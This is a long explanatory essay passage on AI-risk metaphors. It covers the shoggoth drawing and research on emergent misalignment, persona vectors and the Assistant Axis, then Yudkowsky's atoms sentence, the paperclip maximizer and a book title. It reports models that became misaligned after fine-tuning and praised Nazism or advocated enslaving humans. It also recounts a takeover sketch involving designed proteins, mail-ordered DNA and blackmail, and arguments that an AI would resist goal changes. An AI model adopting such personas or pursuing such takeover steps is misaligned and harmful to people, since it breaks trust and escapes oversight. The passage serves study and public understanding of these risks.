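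The most worrying reply argued that a model cannot simulate a person atom by atom, so it must save computation by reasoning about which details matter. According to this argument, whatever does the reasoning must be at least as capable as the cleverest character it can portray. If a future model could portray a character with general intelligence, the process behind the character would also be generally intelligent, and might have its own goals and control every character it portrays. Robert_AIZI answered with Janus's comparison that physics produces intelligent people without being intelligent or wanting anything. The first commenter replied that physics does not need to save computation, but offered no direct evidence that language models work in the way described and called the considerations on either side indecisive. This is the main disagreement between the two pictures, and a chatbot's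 answers will not settle it.

Gwern, a well-known writer on AI, made the simpler objection that masks don't think. Something must do the acting, so it makes more sense to imagine an actor under the mask than an endless stack of masks. He thought jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, supported this, because a second role tends to replace the assistant instead of being worn on top of it. RogerDearnaley saw no conflict between the two pictures, and said he had always assumed that the shoggoth was masks all the way down: "that's why it has all those eyes." In his version, RLHF enlarges the parts of the creature that already looked friendly instead of attaching anything, and a jailbreak wakes up a different part. This describes the training better than the original drawing does, because it puts the smiley inside the network.

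Other writers kept the distinction between character and model but changed the monster. *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, another LessWrong post, replaces both the shoggoth and the alien actress under the mask with "That-Which-Predicts", an entity defined entirely by its function as an actor. Colin Fraser, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2025), calls Anthropic's chatbot Claude a fictional character and the model that writes its lines the real shoggoth. Fraser's shoggoth generates text that is statistically likely to please the people who rate it, so training on human ratings has altered the creature itself, a change the 2022 drawing leaves out.

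One participant in the discussion had recently explained to somebody, who had thought a shoggoth was "just, like, a generic monster", that shoggoths are intelligences so alien that trying to understand them drives people mad. In this participant's view, a shoggoth could turn out to be a pile of masks, since the metaphor only requires that people don't understand it. Robert_AIZI, who had not read Lovecraft either, conceded the point about the original but added that a symbol communicates badly once enough people misunderstand it, whatever its source. This mattered to him because someone who imagines a strange alien will probably think that humans can't live alongside powerful language models, whereas someone who imagines a pile of masks may think they can, as long as the model keeps a friendly one on. Others thought the second conclusion too optimistic, because a big enough pile would include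 a malign superintelligence, which might need to escape only once, and because nobody knew how to make a mask that was friendly in every situation.

The drawing distinguishes a model from the character it presents, which is useful to anyone who has encountered only the character. Even Robert_AIZI, who had objections to the drawing, thought it got across a lot of understanding in few words. One commenter went too far in dismissing the debate by saying that the analogy spreads well but contains no particular insight about language models.

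### What the drawing keeps, drops and adds

The table marks the four steps of the standard argument for three versions of the shoggoth, assuming the viewer or reader does not already know the argument.

| Step | First drawing | Labelled version | Lovecraft's novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept |
| 2. Orthogonality | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3. Instrumental convergence | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
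| 4. Capability | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

"Partly" is generous for the first drawing, since a newcomer would need to know what GPT-3 and RLHF are. A newcomer who was told could say that training made the system look friendly without changing what was underneath. This is close to step 1, but step 1 is about goals, and the drawing shows none. It would fit equally well with Janus's description of a base model as having no goals. The labelled version explains which stage of training produced each part, but not what the creature is trying to do.

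The case that the drawing leaves out steps 2 to 4 is stronger. The creature looks alien, which may suggest that a mind could have alien goals, but a viewer would not learn from this that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Nothing in the picture shows it gathering resources or resisting a shutdown. Its size might suggest that it could overpower people, but there are no people in the drawing. Readers who find steps 2 to 4 there are adding them. O'Toole, for example, interprets the shoggoths as indifferent to humanity's desires and needs. That is a fair statement of the standard argument, but indifference is not in the drawing or in @TetraspaceWest's explanation of it.

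The clearest thing the drawing adds is a single creature. One body suggests one mind, and the "masks all the way down" exchange shows how much argument that claim needs. The horror was deliberate, since @TetraspaceWest described the drawing as an incomprehensible eldritch horror, and "eldritch" was a favourite word of Lovecraft's. The standard argument doesn't need horror. A system that pursued the wrong goal could look dull, but a frightened viewer may conclude that the danger lies in how strange the system is.

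It is less clear that the drawing adds the idea of deceit. In the first drawing, the mask is too small to hide anything and the developers put it there. So if anyone is being fooled, either a company is fooling the public or, as @lovetheusers's post suggests, people are fooling themselves. But O'Toole writes that the mask lets the creature pretend to care about humans, which makes the creature the deceiver. Alexander rejects that reading when he discusses a chat in which GPT told him that it liked him. He thinks GPT neither liked him nor lied to him, because it was working out what a character would reply.

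## Whether research on language models supports the mask picture

Researchers cannot test a drawing, but they can test the statements it suggests. The shoggoth with a smiley face suggests three about language models:

1. The surface claim: the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes only how the model appears.
2. The unity claim: a single thing, with a character or goals of its own, lies beneath the assistant.
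3. The hostility claim: that thing is hostile to people, or at least alien to them.

The surface claim could be true without the other two, since a thin layer of friendliness might cover nothing unified at all.

Researchers also disagree about what an assistant is. Lambert asks whether later training conceals a stable agent, selects one of the characters that the base model can already produce, or constructs a default character in a system with no single self. These accounts lead to different predictions:

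- Hidden agent: the model has goals of its own and plays the assistant only while that serves them. Signs of the same goals should then appear whichever character the model is producing, and knowing the assistant's character would not be enough to predict what the model does in unusual situations.
- Selection: the base model learned many characters from its training text, as Janus argued in "Simulators", and later training picks out one and refines it. Internal patterns for good and bad characters should then exist before the later training, and a small push should replace one whole character with another.
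- Construction: later training assembles the assistant from parts and adds new ones. The assistant should then have combinations of traits that no character in the training text had, and the network should contain patterns that the base model lacked.

Selection and construction are hard to tell apart in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view between them, in which later training shapes the assistant from fragments of many speakers. The assistant would then get its values from those fragments, including values its developers never intended.

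### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In the best-known test, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an unmentioned security flaw. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice, all in reply to harmless questions.

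The researchers asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers for harm. They counted 20% of the retrained model's answers as misaligned and none of the original's. When they retrained the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. They first reported the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models, one on secure code, another to comply with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for it, for example for teaching. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The researchers infer that the intention behind the answers matters. Someone who puts flaws in another person's code is probably malicious, unless that person asked for them for a lesson. This fits the selection account, which holds that training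 a model on text a malicious character would write makes that character more likely in all contexts.

The comparison with teaching is less secure than the basic effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.75% to 4.25% of the time, and three trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 7.25% of the time. The intervals around these figures are wide and overlap, so the results don't show that the educational version is worse, but there was no sign that it protected the models.

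Betley and colleagues also retrained a model that had no mask, the base version of Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Training it on insecure code could not simply have removed a layer of friendliness, yet the model still became misaligned at a high rate, whereas copies trained on secure code did not. If a hostile creature had been there from the start, the secure-code copies should have shown it too. The evidence is rough because the base model answered every question with code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a program for a web app, where a single answer can be both insecure code and a hostile remark.

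The researchers describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, which fits a bad character better than a hidden agent with a plan. But eight questions can't rule out such an agent, and the researchers caution that their tests may not predict harm in practice.

If there were one creature under the mask, it should look roughly the same however the mask comes off. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They retrained eight models with publicly available weights on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and separately measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before), so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst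 possible result.

Models with the same overall score often misbehaved in different ways, which weakens the unity claim. In 68% of the 1,317 pairs that scored identically on Betley's eight questions, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Deception came closest to being a common core because it rose in every model, but the models already had high rates of it before the retraining.

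Susceptibility also varied widely, from an average change of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen's score may be near zero because the retraining method reached only some parts of that network. Betley and colleagues had found the effect clearest in the most recent OpenAI models they tried, but here the two newest models changed least. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset and used language models as judges, so small differences in their ranking mean little.

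Another experiment supports a version of the surface claim. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models seemed aligned in standard tests but gave misaligned answers in contexts related to coding, and did so more often when the data had contained more insecure code. The pattern held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. So a model can look friendly in an evaluation and behave badly elsewhere. But the researchers had trained the bad behaviour into these models, and it returned in settings like the ones where they had trained it, so the result is not evidence of a creature that was there before that training.

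### Characters as directions inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it has changed character or dropped a pretence, so they have also looked inside the network. As the network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many traits correspond roughly to directions in that space. Researchers can find a trait's direction by averaging the activations for text that shows the trait and subtracting the average for text that doesn't. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes. If the trait becomes stronger, the direction helps to cause it.

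*Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, found such directions for traits that included "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, reports that the same directions respond to training data, instructions and examples given within a conversation. This suggests that retraining a model is somewhat like telling it which character to play, as the selection account predicts. The "evil" direction also breaks down into narrower ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which respond to passages on those subjects in the pre-training text, so this kind of hostility isn't alien.

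The directions form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from copies of a base model saved during its training, and found that vectors from early copies could still steer the finished assistant. It concludes that pre-training sets the persona and later training "only tunes its volume". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that emotions could be detected as well in base models as in their assistant versions. Both findings favour the view that later training selects a persona rather than constructing one. They support the surface claim only in a limited sense, because weakening a trait can change most of the answers a user sees.

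In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied the idea to the insecure-code effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how much more active each became in GPT-4o after training on wrong answers. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 in turn and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment.

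The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the retrained models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm and satire. In this experiment, then, the researchers found stock villains and sarcastic writers beneath the assistant.

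Wang and colleagues also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, where a model receives only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. A score contains no description of a villain, so the villain probably came from what the model had already learned. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of these models' written reasoning.

The change was easy to undo. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the retrained GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the broad misalignment was easier to remove than the specific habit of writing insecure code. The researchers say that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

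Other groups have repeated parts of this on different models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four open-weight models. Steering raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back close to normal. They found that text on a relevant subject was not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the answers or their machine-written phrasing played an important part. This complicates the simple account in which a model treats its training data as evidence about who it is supposed to be. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned a model's answer to each question would be afterwards, so part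 of the result was already latent in the model.

Retraining can also change more than the choice of character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares the internal direction that separates true statements from false ones in an aligned and a misaligned version of a Llama model. The two directions are roughly 55 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.58), which is too large a difference to call a surface change. This does not by itself show that the misaligned model represents different statements as true.

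All this work may undercount the patterns that later training creates. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pre-training may be easier for people to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would mostly find patterns that support the view that later training selects from what pre-training produced.

### The assistant's place among the characters

The studies above mostly concern bad characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines where the ordinary assistant sits among all the others. The researchers had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and hive. Each role answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles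 differed most.

In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters to professional, helpful ones. The correlation between any two models' versions of this difference was above 0.92. The default assistant was almost at the professional extreme, while it fell in the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles.

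Lu and colleagues then used the axis from the finished assistants to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models began to describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters already in the base model, and acquires further associations, such as being an AI, in later training. This supports the selection claim, with later training also adding some new traits. It counts against the crudest form of the surface claim, because the base model already had friendly characters before it was trained as an assistant.

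Steering the models away from the assistant produced different results in each model. Qwen tended to invent a human life, and in one answer claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma usually took on non-human characters, and Llama split evenly between human and non-human ones. Steered further, Llama and Gemma lapsed into mystical, theatrical prose. The list of roles included one named "eldritch", which was among those least like Qwen's assistant. On this map, that creature is one character among hundreds, rather than lying underneath them all as the drawing suggests.

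People often take a chatbot's strange moments for a glimpse of the shoggoth. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in simulated conversations, 100 on each of four subjects, and tracked the tested models' positions along the axis. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI itself. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer afterwards, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone did not explain the harm, since the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon led to more harmful answers.

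The researchers could limit the drift by setting a floor τ on ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how far the model's activations h lie along the axis v. They replaced h with h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), which changes nothing above the floor and otherwise adds enough of v to bring the model back up to it. With good settings, this cut harmful answers to a set of hostile role-play prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without reducing their scores on four tests of ability.

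Lu and colleagues conclude that later training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant, which is close to what the drawing's small mask suggests. However, they built their map from role-play, so it could not show a goal that belonged to no role. Differences between characters also explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers, but they did not check it for hidden goals.

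### How much the assistant explains

Marks and colleagues bring much of this evidence together in the persona selection model. On this account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the chatbot behaves. They do not claim the idea is new. Lindsey worked on this paper as well as *Persona vectors* and *The Assistant Axis*, so the three are not independent support, though the OpenAI team and Vetter's group in Bonn reached compatible results.

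The essay leaves open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. At one extreme is the masked shoggoth, a model with alien aims that could stop playing the Assistant. At the other is an "operating system" that runs the character and has no goals. Between them is a router, a simple mechanism that learns which character to bring out and when. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could produce a character who lies. With a router, it could instead switch, for that subject only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. No character would then be lying, but the user would still come away with a false belief.

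If the shoggoth behind the mask had goals of its own, they might show when nobody is addressing the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model continued the text as though it came from a code file, much as a base model would. They say this is typical in their experience, and they consider it evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

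The second test is harder to explain if the model is purely a predictor. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request for help with a mass poisoning if it landed tails. The model reliably prefers tasks like the puzzle. The message broke off before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads", the result that led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 variants, while the base model gave the two results about equal chances.

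Later training had therefore changed the model's predictions even in a user's line, which contradicts the surface claim. Someone who defends the hidden-agent view can say that the model itself now has preferences. Others can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. On either reading, the preferences match the Assistant's and are not alien to it. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the matter.

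The best evidence for the construction account comes from new or arbitrary traits. Marks and colleagues cite work that found features specific to the later-trained version of a model, though in one case these were less than 1% of all the features. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up the characters' traits. Some were meaningless quirks, such as mentioning crows or bees after an unrelated cue. It's unlikely that any character in the pre-training text had these habits, so the training on stories probably added them. But the transfer also shows that the model uses some of the same machinery for the assistant and for human characters, which fits the selection account.

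The balance could shift as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks trained from scratch can learn to play chess and Go better than any human, and since they have read no text, their goal-directed play can't come from a character. So a hidden agent is possible in principle, and longer training on tasks gives it more chance to form. Marks and colleagues say their model did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, but they did not measure this.

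### Where the picture helps and where it misleads

The friendly assistant is one of several characters a model can produce, as the drawing suggests. Someone who judges a model by chatting with it may not see the others, which can appear when the subject or context changes or after a modest amount of further training.

The mask picture misleads about where the danger lies. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the harm came from another mask, a different persona the model took on, rather than from a monster behind the mask. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in assistants to come mostly from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They find this encouraging because researchers can use the many human examples of these traits to learn what they look like inside a network. But this is encouraging only if there is no hidden agent, which nobody has shown.

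Some outputs that look like glimpses of the monster come from stories about AI. When Marks and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 finish a sentence about a secret goal that it must not reveal, it wrote "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that its later training encouraged that goal, and suggest that the model learned it from the AI characters in its training text.

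## "The AI does not hate you", the paperclip maximizer and "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

The paperclips that Claude Opus 4 gave as its secret goal come from a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003. The paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, and the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are all much closer to the standard argument than the shoggoth is. Their authors also gave reasons at length, so readers can compare each short form with the text it came from.

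### The passage around the atoms sentence

The slogan "The AI does not hate you" comes from a sentence in Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). In the printed book, the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you". The better-known wording, "does not hate you, nor does it love you", comes from the draft Yudkowsky put online. He let anyone copy the draft if they credited him and left the text unaltered, but people who repeat the sentence often change it slightly, for example from "made out of atoms" to "made of atoms".

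Yudkowsky wrote the passage to correct how people imagine an AI smarter than they are. He thought most of them pictured a human genius, who might patent inventions or make money on the stock market. That makes a good story, because the hero can still beat a genius. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine instead a mind that thinks like a person but a million times faster, so that it gets through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He argued that physics allows this, since the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about half a millionth of the speed of light.

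An obvious reply is that this mind would still have to wait for people to carry out its orders. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a human civilization locked in a box, which can affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few microns a second. Its people would put all their effort into building faster arms. He then sketched one way in which an AI might do the same:

1. It learns how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins for particular jobs.
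2. It emails the matching DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones.

Yudkowsky guessed that this plan would take about a week, and stressed that it was only the one he had happened to think of. An AI with good molecular machines could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would kill everyone unless the AI took account of the effect on living things. The sentence about atoms comes next, and then he tells readers that they will have lost before they finish thinking "I should do something".

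Most of the passage, then, is an argument for step 4 (capability). Yudkowsky argues for step 1 (goals) elsewhere in the chapter, for example where he complains that neural networks are opaque, and that programs developed by simulated evolution usually do what the programmers asked but may also do something else.

### The sentence clause by clause

Yudkowsky first rules out hatred, and with it the vengeful machines of science fiction films. He then rules out love, which matters more to the argument, because people might expect an AI to be kind if its makers wanted it to be, or if it was wise. That leaves indifference, which the last part of the sentence explains is dangerous because people are made of matter that the AI can use. The words "something else" leave the goal open, so the sentence covers an AI that wants to prove theorems as well as one that wants paperclips.

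The sentence can be read as keeping steps 2 (orthogonality) and 3 (instrumental convergence) and dropping steps 1 and 4. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* entry, which Yudkowsky helped to write, gives this reading some support. It lists the sentence among the ideas that a paperclip maximizer illustrates, and its two parent topics are orthogonality and instrumental convergence. But in the list of theses that he challenged Caplan to deny, Yudkowsky put orthogonality first and used the atoms only to explain instrumental convergence. He wrote there that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. The AI would give up the paperclips it could have made from you.

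The list is a better guide than the sentence. A newcomer would not learn step 2 from the sentence, because it doesn't mention intelligence. A lawnmower doesn't hate or love you either, but that isn't evidence that a very intelligent machine could have any goal. The newcomer would learn about half of step 3, that an AI might take resources for its own purposes and harm people by doing so, but not the other half, about keeping people from shutting the system down.

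The reading is right about step 1, since a newcomer would not learn from the sentence why the makers ended up with an AI that doesn't love anyone. It is also right about step 4, though less obviously. "Can use" means that the atoms would be useful, not that the AI could take them from somebody who resisted. Yudkowsky had just spent several pages on how it could, so the sentence leaves out the step he mainly defends in the surrounding passage.

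Another problem is that people who hear the sentence without the chapter are likely to read "can use" as "will use". In the same part of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns against jumping from what an AI could do to what it would do, which he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. For example, an AI that could bake an enormous cheesecake might not want one.

The sentence also adds the idea that a human body is raw material worth having. As a literal prediction this is weak, because all human bodies together make up less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass, and an AI that needed atoms would have little reason to start with people. The argument doesn't depend on this prediction, because people would also die if an AI used up the things they live on, as many animals have died out when farmers cleared their habitat.

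### Why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone

People are indifferent to most ants and seldom go out of their way to kill them. An AI with no feelings about humans might likewise ignore them, especially since asteroids and other planets contain so much more material.

Soares has replied that the AI doesn't have to choose between the asteroids, the Sun and the Earth's living things. It could use all of them, as long as the living things supplied more energy than it took to collect them. He estimated that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but warned that he was quoting the figure from memory. The AI could also kill people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

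Soares also gave a reason an AI might kill people deliberately. People who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first, and killing them might be easier than watching them for ever. When others pointed out that humans haven't killed all the cows, Soares answered that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people are fond of them.

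Critics respond that an AI would have to give up very little to spare humanity. Yudkowsky has estimated part of that amount. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth's sunlight would lose less than half a billionth of its energy. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, even though he could easily afford to.

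But the figure also supports the other side. Let c be the share of the AI's resources needed to spare people, and k the share it would be willing to use for that. The AI spares people if k is greater than c. If it is completely indifferent to them, k = 0 and it won't give up any resources to spare them. But if c is half a billionth, a k of one billionth would be enough.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued along these lines. He uses "kindness" for the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want, and his argument concerns tiny amounts of it. He thinks that caring about whatever weak creatures exist is reasonably common among humans, and that an AI might well share the trait to a small degree. Soares answered that getting a very capable AI to care even slightly, and to keep caring after it has thought its goals through, is almost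 as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Neither has persuaded the other. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a LessWrong post collecting their exchanges, describes the question as unresolved and the participants as tired of arguing. Christiano thought that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He also warned that an AI might care about what happens to people in ways that conflict with what they want for themselves. Another participant feared that readers would conclude they had an even chance of a long and comfortable life, and stop worrying. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes further than Christiano and treats survival without power as likely. On that view, AI systems with a slight regard for human welfare would let people live well on a tiny part of the available resources,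 but people would never regain control.

Trade is a weaker hope, since a sufficiently capable AI would need little that people could offer. Soares argued that such an AI could take a person apart and build a better trading partner from the same atoms.

Few would deny that an AI would give up some resources by sparing humanity. The disputed claim is that it would care about people too little to matter, or not at all, which Yudkowsky expresses as "nor loves you". Whether that is true depends on step 1.

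### The first clause as a book title

In 2019 the British journalist Tom Chivers published *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a book about the rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writing. The title keeps only the first clause of Yudkowsky's sentence, which sounds reassuring on its own. It leaves out "nor does it love you", which tells the reader that the AI is indifferent, and the clause about atoms, which gives the reason to be afraid, so none of the argument's four steps remains.

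It makes a good title for people who know the rest of the sentence, because they supply the threat themselves. Other people have to get the threat from the subtitle, *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*. To explain the title to readers of his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson first had to quote the whole sentence in *Book Review*. He then added that, unless people take extreme care to align the AI's values with their own, it might wipe them out as a by-product of pursuing whatever it does value, much as humans wiped out woolly mammoths and moas. His explanation restores step 1, which even the full sentence lacks.

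Later in the review, Aaronson jokes that an alternative title for nerds could be "The Normal People Do Not Hate You (Not All of Them, Anyway)". The joke depends on "do not hate you" being reassuring, whereas Yudkowsky's sentence uses the clause in a warning.

### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses paperclips to make two points. Early in the paper he argues that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence could serve humanity without any wish to rebel, or it could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist every attempt to change that goal. This illustrates step 2.

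Bostrom returns to the paperclips near the end, where he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the system's goals, and it starts turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. This version of the example also covers steps 1 and 3. Bostrom still concludes that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help them survive other dangers such as nanotechnology.

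The later LessWrong entry defines the maximizer more precisely. The AI chooses the action with the greatest expected value of Σ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the number of seconds that paperclip i lasts and the sum covers every paperclip that ever exists. Humans don't appear in this formula, so the AI neither hates nor loves them, and they matter to it only if they affect this sum.

The formula also explains why the AI would not adopt a wiser goal. It would judge the change by its present goal, and the change would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom used the same reasoning to reassure readers about a friendly superintelligence. Someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, so a system that really cared about people would want to go on caring about them.

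GreaterWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, a copy of the LessWrong entry as it stood in September 2020, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal has little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the AI had a noble aim, readers might argue about whether it justified the deaths. The harmless goal also helps to suggest that the problem is general, because if even this goal ends in catastrophe, many others might.

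People disagree about who came up with the paperclip maximizer. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) quotes a version of the entry that credited Bostrom's 2003 paper. The entry's edit history on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for researchers, shows that editors replaced an account of conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom with a claim that Yudkowsky mentioned the example first, on the Extropians' mailing list.

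They also renamed the entry, which is now LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The AI in it wants tiny, paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles. According to a historical note, many people had taken the story to be about an AI whose makers told it to produce paperclips. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure, because the people specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the AI some other goal but its internal processes lead it to one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The boat that circled for points is an outer alignment failure, and the system that learned to look for green arrows instead of the maze's exit is an inner one.

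The difference affects which solutions people favor. On the popular reading, the solution is to word instructions carefully, or to build an AI with enough common sense to know that nobody wants that many paperclips. Neither would help if training had given the AI a goal nobody asked for, because it could understand what people meant and still pursue that goal.

But the sources themselves partly support the popular reading. Bostrom described programmers making an error in the goal system, but didn't say whether they chose the wrong goal or failed to install the right one. He ended the same paragraph by advising readers to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it, which is the moral of genie stories. One of the other examples in LessWrong's entry is still an outer failure, in which an AI meant to increase smiles as a measure of happiness reshapes every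 human face. The note is good evidence of what Yudkowsky says he meant, but not that there was a single original meaning that everyone later lost.

Journalists changed the story in a different way. In an article headed "Frankenstein's paperclips", which also appears on Innovation Toronto as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, the AI "decides to amass" as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom's AI has that goal from the start and makes its decisions to achieve it. An AI that chooses paperclips sounds mad, and Frankenstein's creature turns on its maker out of resentment, a motive that the example was supposed to exclude.

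A commenter on Aaronson's review thought the story worked badly as a prediction but extremely well as a metaphor for existing technology. The commenter gave the example of YouTube, where, according to one of its engineers, the recommendation system promoted conspiracy videos because the few people hooked on them watched so many. This version keeps the gap between a measure and what people want, but drops superintelligence and the struggle for control. The commenter was sure that nobody would ever grind people down for the iron in their blood.

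Another commenter linked to *Universal Paperclips*, which the game designer Frank Lantz released in 2017, and remarked that the clip maximizer doesn't hate you but you can learn to love it. The player plays the AI, starting with a button that makes one paperclip per click. The player buys wire and machines, gradually earns the trust of the human owners, then releases drones that hypnotise humanity, and finally launches probes that turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. The game probably teaches step 3 better than any written version, because players want more wire and more control only to raise the count. It also comes close to demonstrating step 2, because it has an intelligent person pursue a worthless goal with great ingenuity.

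### The 2025 title as a conditional

Little, Brown and Company published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the United States on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The British subtitle is *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. According to its Wikipedia article, the book was on the *New York Times* bestseller list for 5 October.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim. "Anyone" means that a single builder is enough, with no exception for a careful company or a well-meaning government. But the title doesn't predict that everyone will die, and somebody could accept it and still feel optimistic because they expected no one to build the thing. In this respect it is better than "AI doom", since it leaves people a choice. Penguin, the British publisher, makes this choice explicit on the book's page, telling readers that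 it is not too late to change course.

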